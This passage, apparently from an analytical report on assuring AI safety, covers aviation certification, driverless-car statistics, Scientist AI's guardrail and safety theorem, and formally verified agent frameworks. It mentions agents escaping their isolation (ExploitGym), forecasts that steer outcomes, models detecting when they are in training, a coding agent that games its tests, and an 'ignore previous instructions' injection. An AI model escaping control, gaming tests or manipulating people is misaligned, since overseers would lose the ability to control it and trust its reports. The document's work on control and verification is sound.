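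In a 2026 paper, EASA says developers must show that the system does its job safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. They need written requirements, robustness tests, monitoring in service and a clear link to the safety assessment of the aircraft or service. They must also control how they collect, select and label the training data, because a model's behaviour depends on its data and training as well as its code.

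This approach suits narrow tools. Developers can define the domain of ACAS Xu as ranges of distance, angle and speed. Defining the domain of an agent that reads the web is much harder.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. A fixed system is easier to certify because the evidence collected before approval still applies to the system in use.

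Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes another objection, from the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, to "black box" systems whose processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. The ACAS Xu networks are arguably black boxes in this sense, since nobody can read their 13,000 numbers and explain the advice. Yet engineers know more about the networks' behavior in certain situations than about the behavior of many readable programs. A regulator that required systems to be understandable, and did not accept proof of their behavior instead, would exclude one of the best-supported uses of neural networks in aviation.

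None of this evidence directly demonstrates a failure rate of 10^-9 per flight hour. A learned component whose failure could bring down an aircraft would still need a backup.

### Driverless cars

Driving is a bounded task, but nobody can list everything a car might meet on a city street. The competition results for traffic signs also suggest that proofs about a car's vision system are a long way off. Evidence of the car's reliability therefore has to come mainly from driving it.

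Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driving that would take. Americans had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to cover this distance without a death:

3 / (1.09 x 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before they went on sale. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

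Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven a comparable distance with paying passengers. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. It also reports that its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 82 percent fewer with any reported injury, than human drivers in the same areas over the same period, regardless of who was at fault.

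Some of the percentages are based on very few crashes. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports 45 fewer serious crashes and 707 fewer crashes with any injury. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 48 serious crashes over that distance and that Waymo's cars had about three. If the human figure is exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 82 to 99 percent. Waymo's cars are very probably much better than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries, but nobody can yet tell whether they are six times better or fifty times better.

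Waymo produced the analysis, so some caution is necessary. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates called the company's data incomplete when it published an earlier update. The record also covers many versions of the software and applies only to the places where Waymo chose to operate.

Deaths are still too rare for firm conclusions. Waymo would need to drive three billion miles without a death to show that its cars cause at most one per billion miles, about a tenth of the rate for human drivers. That would take more than 14 years at the four million miles a week that Alvarez reports, and showing a hundredth of the human rate would take more than 140 years.

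Waymo could collect this evidence by starting in a few neighbourhoods and expanding when the results were good, because one crash usually harms few people. Developers can't take that approach when a single failure could kill thousands. Even with cars, a bad software update could affect the whole fleet on the same day.

### Many narrow services instead of one agent

If narrow tools are safer, it might be possible to get general ability by combining many of them. K. Eric Drexler proposed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and called it Comprehensive AI Services. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so a person with a new kind of problem could ask for a tool that solves it. Together, the services could do almost anything, although no single service would pursue its own goals across tasks.

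People planning a hospital, for example, might use one service to forecast patient numbers, another to draw floor plans and a third to check them against fire regulations. They would compare the plans and decide what to build. Drexler argued that AI research can be divided in the same way. AI could then speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself.

Vibecheck, the prover that came second in the verification competition, is a small example of the pattern. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they had AI write it. The finished prover does one job and runs without the AI that wrote it.

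Critics object that a combination of services may behave as an agent even if none of its parts does. Suppose one service makes plans, another writes messages, a third sends them, and ordinary software repeats the cycle until it reaches a goal. The whole system would look like an agent from the outside, and companies would have a reason to build it because waiting for people to approve each step is slow.

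Drexler replies that connecting services does not, on its own, give them a common goal. Somebody has to link planning to action, and developers can choose to keep the two separate. They can also make it hard for services to work together against people by training them differently, limiting what information they can exchange, and rewarding some for finding faults in the others' proposals.

OpenAI's ExploitGym agents got around the company's attempt to keep them apart, which shows how important those precautions are. It also shows that a rule against communication is of little use unless the software enforces it. The case does not refute Drexler, who recommended differently trained services with bounded tasks, because the ExploitGym agents were general agents with similar tasks.

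Drexler's reply shows that people could avoid turning services into agents, but it gives little reason to expect that they will. Many AI products today are the same general model with different instructions, so they aren't really separate services, and they share the model's flaws as well as its abilities.

Combining truly narrow tools also weakens the original safety argument. A hundred tools form 4,950 possible pairs, and each pair might interact in a way that neither tool's designers considered, so a complete list of hazards for each tool does not cover the whole system. Engineers can reduce the number of possible interactions by allowing only a few fixed connections, but each connection they remove also takes away some of the generality that the collection was meant to provide.

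### What a narrow tool gives up

A narrow tool is often better than a general model at its own task. Its main disadvantage in capability is that it cannot do anything else. Someone has to recognise a need, define the task, collect data and build the tool before anyone can use it. It may be impossible to build a narrow tool for work that nobody can define in advance, such as running a new kind of company.

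Protein design shows how this comparison is changing. Biologists have mostly used specialised AI models such as RFdiffusion to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, for instance to block a molecule involved in disease. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

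The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for every target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19 percent, though a fair comparison would need the same targets and tests.

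In a second experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and similar proteins. The new versions still attached to their targets in 128 of 182 cases in one group and 179 of 272 in another. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of protein design, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7 percent of its designs, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

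The specialised tools therefore still contribute, but their lead is small and may already be gone on some tasks. As general models catch up, a laboratory that insists on narrow tools is at a growing disadvantage, because it has to maintain several programs while a competitor can describe the whole job to one model in plain language.

An 11 percent success rate is also no reason to avoid a general model here, because researchers test each design in the laboratory and lose little by discarding the failures. Other parts of the work, such as preventing anyone from producing something dangerous, do need extreme reliability.

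Narrowness does not protect against that danger. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a program that the researchers had built to find new medicines. It normally penalised molecules that were likely to be toxic. When the researchers reversed this setting, the program took less than six hours to propose 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. The program was working correctly, so neither a low failure rate nor a proof that it met its specification would have prevented the result.

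A general model can also recreate narrow tools that someone has tried to withhold. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's model, with its biological content filters off, excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and designing proteins. Withholding a dangerous tool therefore offers less protection once people can use a capable general agent. The hazard list for such tools has to include the people who use them and the laboratories that can turn a design into a substance.

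## AI that predicts but does not act

Instead of building a narrow tool that does only one task, designers could build an AI system that answers questions on any subject but does not pursue goals. People or separate software would decide what to do with the answers.

### Tools, oracles and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, as a tool rather than an agent. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only shows the user its calculation, including likely effects and alternatives. A driver who dislikes the suggested route can choose another, and misleading the driver would not help Google Maps achieve anything.

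People can reject a bad plan only if they recognise that it is bad. *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that offers two plans for preventing human suffering, one of which is to kill everybody. Nobody would pick that one, but a long technical plan could have a drawback that its summary leaves out. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI is one of its owner's most powerful resources, so the best plan for many goals may be to let it act. The AI could recommend this without having any goal of its own.

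*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* classes Karnofsky's tool AI as a kind of oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote an early paper on controlling oracles, *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe such work as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They would rather train an AI that is very unlikely to develop preferences.

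Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI tools that only predict or advise will lose out to agents that can act. One reason is economic. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In chess matches where players could consult programs, human judgment was once an advantage, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong move, increasingly decided games.

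Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. Similarly, medical researchers who check results during a trial can often stop after a fraction of the planned number of patients. An agent can also do whatever a tool can, by taking no other actions, so Gwern concludes that the best agent will be at least as good as the best tool.

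This comparison measures performance but not harm. Where one wrong action could be catastrophic, a designer may want to remove the agent's additional actions. The economic argument is harder to answer, because a company that accepts more risk can sell a faster product.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system that takes no actions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. For example, a navigation app that sends thousands of drivers down the same quiet road makes that road busy.

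Suppose that an AI publishes the chance that a shaky bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 50 percent or lower, most depositors leave their money where it is, and the bank has a 20 percent chance of failing. If the forecast is higher, they rush to withdraw, and the chance rises to 99 percent. Two different forecasts are then correct:

| Published forecast | Depositors | Actual chance of failure | Average squared error |
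|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Mostly stay | 20% | 0.16 |
| 99% | Rush to withdraw | 99% | 0.0099 |

The last column compares the forecast with the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. If developers rewarded the AI for publishing accurate forecasts, it could learn to publish a 99 percent chance of failure and so cause the collapse, even though nobody gave it a goal that involved harming banks.

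Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose regulators rescue the bank whenever the published forecast exceeds 50 percent, and a rescue cuts its chance of failure from 80 percent to 5 percent. Then no published forecast can be accurate. The closest is 50 percent, which triggers no rescue and so is 30 points too low.

Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a consistent forecast q as

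q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q))

Here Q is the predictor's probability for an event y in context x, and "do" marks something an intervention sets rather than something the predictor observes. In this design, the predictor answers such what-if questions for different values of q. Separate software then chooses the number to publish, using criteria that people wrote and can audit. For the bank, a rule that picks the consistent answer with less predicted harm would yield 20 percent.

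The approach depends on good answers to the what-if questions, and *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes getting them as an open problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also considers asking the AI to predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no influence. The AI would then have no reason to favour a forecast for its effects, but publishing the forecast could still make it wrong about the real world.

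### Keeping "someone said X" apart from "X is true"

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI, and many of his co-authors work there. Their design starts with the training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue text written by people, who often write to persuade or to get something they want. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent when it had only learned to predict text. Bengio and his colleagues want their AI to treat the goals in human writing as evidence about the writers rather than as patterns to copy.

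Lu and Bengio propose to convert the data through epistemic contextualisation, which marks each record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something, with the date and place. In their example, a company states that its product is safe. The dataset records only that the company said so, and the predictor has to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

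Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of such products are safe, and that companies describe 99 percent of their safe products and 95 percent of their unsafe ones as safe. By Bayes's theorem, a company's statement that its product is safe raises the chance that it is safe only from 80 to about 81 percent. If an independent laboratory that reports faults in 5 percent of safe products and 60 percent of unsafe ones then reports a fault in this one, the chance drops to about 26 percent. A thousand copies of the company's press release would hardly change that figure. Similarly, Fornasiere and colleagues expect that if people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the predictor would mainly learn about the people making them.

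Outside mathematics and science, most records would report what someone said, so the predictor's data would rarely include a plain statement that X is true. The predictor might learn to answer "Is X true?" by predicting what people would say about X. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require the system to include the truth of X among the possible explanations whenever someone asserts X. They expect facts to explain the data better than opinions do, because one fact can account for what many people say in many settings. They present this as an assumption and propose tests of it, such as checking whether the predictor's answers stay the same when the wording changes.

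They also state what the labelling step must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. Some of the labelling will be difficult, because a table of laboratory results, for example, is both a set of measurements and a claim by scientists that they made them. If the software labels a fraudulent table as fact, an exact Bayesian treats its contents as certain, and no later evidence can lower that probability. Labelling doubtful records as claims avoids this error but leaves fewer facts to check the claims against.

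### Training without rewards for consequences

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting beliefs and the data:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

P_0 is the prior, or starting beliefs, and D_n is a dataset of n records. The prior covers a vast range of causal models, or descriptions of what causes what, and favours short ones. Updating the prior on D_n gives the posterior. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The network's training loss, a measure of its error, is zero only if all its answers match the posterior.

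For hard questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a possible proof. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages the results over several explanations. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer doesn't need to be neutral, because the predictor can reject misleading or self-serving statements.

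Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the range of models and the data, and not on the effects those answers would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are too limited or the prior is poor.

They require consequence-invariant training to obtain honesty in this sense. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers, but may not reward, rank or select predictors for the effects their answers have. This rules out reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on results in the world, as well as releasing five versions and keeping the one that performs best in use. Developers may add records of what happened after release to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. Companies would find this rule hard to follow, since they normally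 improve products by keeping the versions that work.

Bengio and colleagues use a toy example to show what invariance prevents. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The AI publishes the chance that the next step is to the right, and any figure it publishes between 25 and 75 percent becomes the true chance. The AI could steer the marker to +5 while making only accurate forecasts, by publishing 75 percent whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25 percent whenever it is to the right.

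A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically cannot favour one side. If it pushes the marker right at +3, it must push it equally hard to the left at -3. But it could still hold the marker near 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The amount of protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

### A guardrail that measures added harm

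Scientist AI's other safeguard works after training. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail asks the predictor how likely a specified harm H is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the system stays silent. It compares the two probabilities on the log-odds scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 - p))

added risk = logit(chance of H if released) - logit(chance of H if withheld)

A negative result counts as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer.

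Suppose that α is 0.1. The system may then give an answer only if doing so multiplies the odds of harm by less than e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5 percent. If the chance of harm is one in a million without the answer and 1.2 in a million with it, the added risk is ln(1.2), or about 0.18, so the system withholds the answer. If the chance with the answer is only 1.05 in a million, the added risk is about 0.05, and the system gives the answer.

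The threshold is relative, so the extra risk it permits depends on how dangerous the situation already is. An α of 0.1 permits about one extra catastrophe in ten million cases if the existing risk is one in a million, and about one in a thousand if the existing risk is 1 percent. A target like Russell's one in a hundred million would therefore also need an absolute limit.

Small increases can also add up. A hundred answers that each added 0.09 would all pass the limit on individual answers. If their effects accumulated, the odds of harm would rise by a factor of e^9, or about 8,100, enough to raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 0.8 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the risk added over the whole period of use. Developers would have to show that the limit on each answer keeps the total below A_safe, for example by dividing a fixed amount of allowed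 risk among the answers.

The analysis also replaces any probability below a chosen floor with the floor, to keep log-odds finite. If the floor were one in a million, an answer that raised the risk from one in a trillion to one in two million would seem to add no risk. For a near-zero target, the floor has to be lower than the target, and the predictor's estimates have to be accurate at that level. Their accuracy would be hard to check, as with other very rare failures.

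The same guardrail could screen an agent's actions. Lu and Bengio suggest that if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor could estimate the chance that the patch would fix the weakness, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The guardrail works best where doing nothing is safe. Where silence or inaction can cause harm, as it might in running a power grid, Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs a separate analysis.

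### The safety theorem

Even with these rules, training might by chance produce a predictor with a hidden goal, or one whose errors combine in a harmful way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with giving no answers. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

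The argument concerns harms that take many coordinated errors. For instance, to help a system escape human control, a predictor would probably have to understate the risk on many separate questions, in ways that all supported the same plan. Another example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

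The theorem itself does not assume independence. It sorts predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss, so that it compares predictors that are about equally close to the posterior. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. Then

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

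If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. This bound holds because the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C × R at every stage of training. The overall fraction is a weighted average of those fractions, so it is also at most C × R.

The difficult part is showing that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue from geometry that R is small. A predictor answers an enormous number of questions, so it can be wrong in an enormous number of ways, few of which would help cause a particular harm. The simplest version of the argument treats the predictor's error as an arrow pointing in a random direction. Suppose the space has 1,000 dimensions and 10 of them matter for the harm. On average, 1 percent of the squared error lies in those 10 dimensions. By their formula, the chance that at least half of the squared error lies there is below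 10^-350.

The argument for C relies on consequence-invariant training, in which developers never reward effects, harmful or otherwise. Training therefore has no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors. It could favour them only by accident, if danger correlated with a feature that training does respond to.

However, real networks do not make errors in random directions. Suppose that one network in 1,000 could not recognise gradual manipulation. That weakness could cause all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, and R would then be at least one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which networks commonly err. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because programs written by different people failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been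 independent.

Another weakness of the chatbot example is that the guardrail checks a different AI. If the chatbot is already manipulating people, it supplies the coordination, and the guardrail can allow harm just by being too permissive. An untrained network may give nearly the same estimate whether or not a reply is sent, and so estimate no added harm from any reply. Such networks are probably common at the start of training, in which case R would be close to one and the bound would be useless. The argument seems more convincing for a predictor that answers people's questions than for one that guards a capable agent.

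### What is proved and what is assumed

Most of the safety case depends on premises that Bengio and colleagues argue for but have not proved or tested.

| Premise or result | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C exists as defined |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at the start (small R) | Argued from geometry, not established for any specific harm |
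| Training does not greatly favour them (small C) | Argued from the training rule, untested |
| The network approaches the posterior with enough computing | Assumed |
| "X is true" comes to mean what people intend | Assumed, with tests proposed |
| The guardrail keeps total risk below A_safe when it uses the exact posterior | Assumed, and developers must check it for each use |

A simpler result does not require C to be small. If the guardrail is adequate when it uses the exact posterior, and the network gets close enough to that posterior, the system is safe in the limit. This result does not guarantee safety before the network gets that close.

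Researchers could test the claim about R by training many networks from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. If they found many, R would be too large for the claim to hold. Finding none would be only weak evidence for the claim. If 1,000 networks were tested and all were safe, the rule of three would imply only that the dangerous fraction is probably below 0.3 percent.

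A network may also contain information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps by putting the reasoning into sentences that people and the predictor can check, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, since some of what a network represents may be impossible to put into words.

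### What remains for a near-zero target

C × R is the chance that a training run produces a flawed predictor, much like Littlewood and Rushby's chance that a safety system is imperfect. Even when it is small, it is not a failure rate per hour or per action. Every copy of a flawed predictor would have the same flaw, so checking it against a second copy would not help.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, because it measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm rather than by the harm that would actually occur. If the data contain no sign of a new hazard, an honest predictor will rate it as unlikely and the guardrail will let it through, yet the predictor will still count as safe under the theorem. This is a serious gap for preventing catastrophes, since the worst ones may have no precedent in the data.

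The theorem does not cover misuse either, because an honest answer can help someone build a weapon. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and limit the public version to factual questions that do not ask how an agent would behave. For example, a user could not ask how an expert chemist would make LSD. Another copy of Scientist AI could filter out such questions and others likely to cause harm, but it would miss the same things the first copy misses.

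Contextualisation might offer some protection against attackers who hide commands in text. The words "ignore previous instructions" would enter the system as a record that somebody wrote them, rather than as an order. Bengio and colleagues leave a full treatment of such attacks to future work, and note that this defence does not rule out attacks on the labelling software or on the training data as a whole.

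Finally, the theorem covers one predictor, not an agent built on top of it. A scaffold that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action that would best achieve a goal, and then takes that action, is an agent even if the predictor has no goals. The guardrail might stop the agent's worst actions, but the predictor's lack of goals does not make the whole system safe. Lu and Bengio therefore treat Scientist AI as one layer among several. Another is a silent monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel. The monitor does not query or affect the agent, because a capable agent that noticed the monitoring might change its behaviour.

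### What the design gives up

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes how companies train today's models. The models first learn to imitate a large fraction of everything people have digitised, which gives them encyclopaedic knowledge. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for reasoning that reaches correct answers, for completing tasks with tools and for behaving in ways human raters approve of.

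Scientist AI could keep much of a language model's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues argue that labelling the sources of text adds information without removing any, so a good predictor could in principle still do what a language model does, though they have not tested this. Practising reasoning on fixed problems with known answers also seems compatible with their rule, because the answers do not depend on what the model does to the world. But the predictor could not learn from rewards for completing tasks or pleasing users, which is how current agents gain much of their skill.

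Bengio and colleagues reply to arguments like Gwern's by moving the actions outside the predictor. A scaffold can search databases and run programs, then give the predictor the results to take into account. A learned component may even choose which tools to use, as long as developers reward it for improving the predictor's accuracy and not for effects on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also argues that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments. This approach would recover some of the learning advantage Gwern describes, but not the skill that comes from repeatedly trying a long task and finding out what works.

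The design would also require extra computing. Bengio and colleagues do not plan to start from an existing language model, so developers would have to train the predictor from scratch on converted data. In use, the guardrail needs at least two estimates for each answer, one for releasing it and one for staying silent. If each estimate is an average over ten explanations, the guardrail needs 20 evaluations per answer. A guardrail that took as long as the agent's own work would halve the agent's speed. The guardrail would also block some harmless answers, and a stricter threshold would block more.

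LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", because the same training objective rewards accurate probabilities and penalises the coordinated errors that deception would need. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly claims that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer and more accurate, because the network would come closer to the posterior.

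This is plausible for hidden goals, but high average accuracy can conceal errors on the questions that matter most. If safety questions make up 1 percent of the training weight, a predictor with an average loss of 0.001 could have a loss of up to 0.1 on them. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum weight for such questions, which limits the problem but does not remove it. Accuracy is also only one part of capability. A predictor could be more accurate than any agent about whether a program will work, but a customer who wants the program written, tested and installed might still choose an agent.

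### Experiments so far

No test of a full Scientist AI predictor appears to have been published yet. LawZero's research page describes the design and one set of experiments on existing language models. Researchers altered the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models read a sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. All the models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish random noise from a change that resembles a common training technique. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is in training, which would make its behaviour in training a poorer guide to its behaviour in use. The experiments do not show whether Scientist AI would avoid this problem.

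As an intermediate experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model on contextualised data with their objective, then comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. The retrained model would not meet their requirements, because it would start from a network that had learned to imitate people, but the comparison could show whether the method helps.

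In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that it will use computing resources donated by the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the main components at scale. Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' agents, which is the use that the safety theorem supports least.

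## Proven software around an unproven model

A learned guardrail such as Scientist AI may have the same weaknesses as the agent it checks, and nobody can yet prove that it doesn't. But engineers can prove how some ordinary programs behave on every possible input. So they can leave the AI model unproven and prove the software through which it acts.

### What a software proof establishes

Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a simple case, a file-compression program called lean-zip. Its specification includes this requirement:

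decompress(compress(file, setting)) = file, for every file and every setting

The developers wrote a proof that the implementation, meaning the program itself, meets the requirement. They verified the proof with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

The requirement leaves a lot out. A program that returned every file unchanged would meet it without compressing anything. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by changing it so that it no longer stored data reliably. The database passed its tests, and it could also have been proven to meet a specification that didn't require it to keep the data.

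A proof also depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold for the real system. This includes the specification, the proof checker, the processor and usually the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Engineers can make the trusted base smaller by proving properties of the machine instructions instead of the source code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes proofs of this kind, which hold even if the compiler has bugs.

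### The seL4 kernel and a helicopter under attack

The best-known proven program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which memory and devices each program can use. In 2009, seL4's developers finished a proof that its C code always behaves as its specification requires, which rules out crashes and many common security holes. They assumed that the compiler, some low-level code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly.

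The proof was about 19 times as long as the program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, or about 200,000 with supporting material. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years, or about 435 lines of C per person-year. Another proven program, the CompCert compiler, has proofs eight times as long as its code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

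Changes also took a lot of work. Adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of new proof work. Larger programs are harder still, because the length of a proof seems to grow with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, so proving all of it this way isn't feasible.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried a cheaper arrangement in its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Engineers rebuilt the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and used seL4 to separate the software's parts. They left some parts unproven, including a Linux system that handled the camera. DARPA then gave a team of professional attackers control of that Linux system and six weeks to attack the rest of the helicopter from there. The attackers could crash the camera's software, but they couldn't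 break out of the Linux system or disrupt the flight.

Six weeks of failed attacks would be weak evidence on their own, but they are more convincing alongside a proof that explains why they failed. The helicopter also shows that an unproven, even hostile, program can run inside a proven system, as long as the proof covers everything that separates the program from the controls.

### Proving the software for every action a model could take

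*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a framework, the ordinary software that carries out the actions the model chooses. Moon and Varshney prove properties of the framework without assuming anything about the model.

The first step is to declare an action type, a fixed list of the kinds of action the framework accepts, such as "read this file" or "use this tool", and the details each one needs. In the proof, the model is a procedure with unspecified contents that may return any value of this type. The proof therefore has to hold whether the model is helpful, broken or trying to escape.

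Moon and Varshney next state a policy about the framework's outside effects, such as "read files only from the workspace folder". They write a simplified description of the framework and prove that it obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. They then prove that each step of the detailed version matches a permitted step of the simplified one. Since the two also start in matching states, the detailed version obeys the policy too.

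Their last condition, effect exclusivity, is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the proven framework. If it can also reach the internet through a forgotten network connection, the proof does not cover what it does there. OpenAI's ExploitGym agents escaped through a similar gap. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which limits what the whole process can reach. Sandboxes have flaws too, and Moon and Varshney cite a weakness in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

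Moon and Varshney used this method on PocketFlow, a very small agent framework with four kinds of action. They proved that PocketFlow reads files only from the workspace, uses only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. They believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework. The proof is a modest start, since commercial frameworks may have dozens of kinds of action, and it does not cover timing, hardware or several processes running at once.

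The method's main attraction is that the proof does not weaken as models improve. A more capable model can choose better actions, but they still belong to the declared type. The two-system bound for reactors fails if an agent can search its guardrail for weaknesses, and the proof helps with this problem too. A search through the declared actions would find none that breaks the policy, so to cause harm the agent would need a flaw in the trusted base or a harmful action that the policy allows.

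### A payment agent with limits

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent can take one kind of outside action, Pay(payee, amount). The company has a list of 20 approved payees and allows at most $500 per payment and $2,000 per day. If s is the total already paid today, the framework sends a payment of amount a only if

payee is on the list, 0 < a ≤ 500, and s + a ≤ 2,000

It then adds a to s. If any condition fails, it sends nothing and leaves s unchanged.

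We can prove by induction that the daily total, s, never exceeds $2,000. It starts each morning at 0. If s is at most 2,000 before an action, it is still at most 2,000 afterward, because the framework sends a payment of amount a only after checking that s + a is at most 2,000, and a refused payment leaves s unchanged. The limit therefore holds after every action, however many the agent attempts.

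Testing could not cover all these cases. With 20 payees and 50,000 possible amounts in cents, there are a million possible payments and 10^24 possible sequences of four. The proof covers all of them in a few lines because it does not depend on why the agent chose a payment. Even an agent under an attacker's control could not pay anyone other than those 20 payees or spend more than $2,000 in a day.

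But a small mistake in the rules can undo this. Suppose the programmer forgets the condition 0 < a. The agent pays $2,000 and then requests a payment of -$500. The bank rejects this request, but the framework still reduces its running total to $1,500, so the agent can send another $500 and repeat this all day. The statement "s never exceeds 2,000" is still true and provable, but s no longer equals the amount that has left the account.

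Other failures involve no mistake in the code. An approved supplier might send a false invoice for $400, and the agent might pay it because the invoice looked convincing or someone had manipulated the agent. The payment would meet every condition. Moon and Varshney accept that their method cannot cover honesty or deception, which depend on what words mean. The company could require a matching purchase order, but the framework can check only its records, not whether the goods actually arrived.

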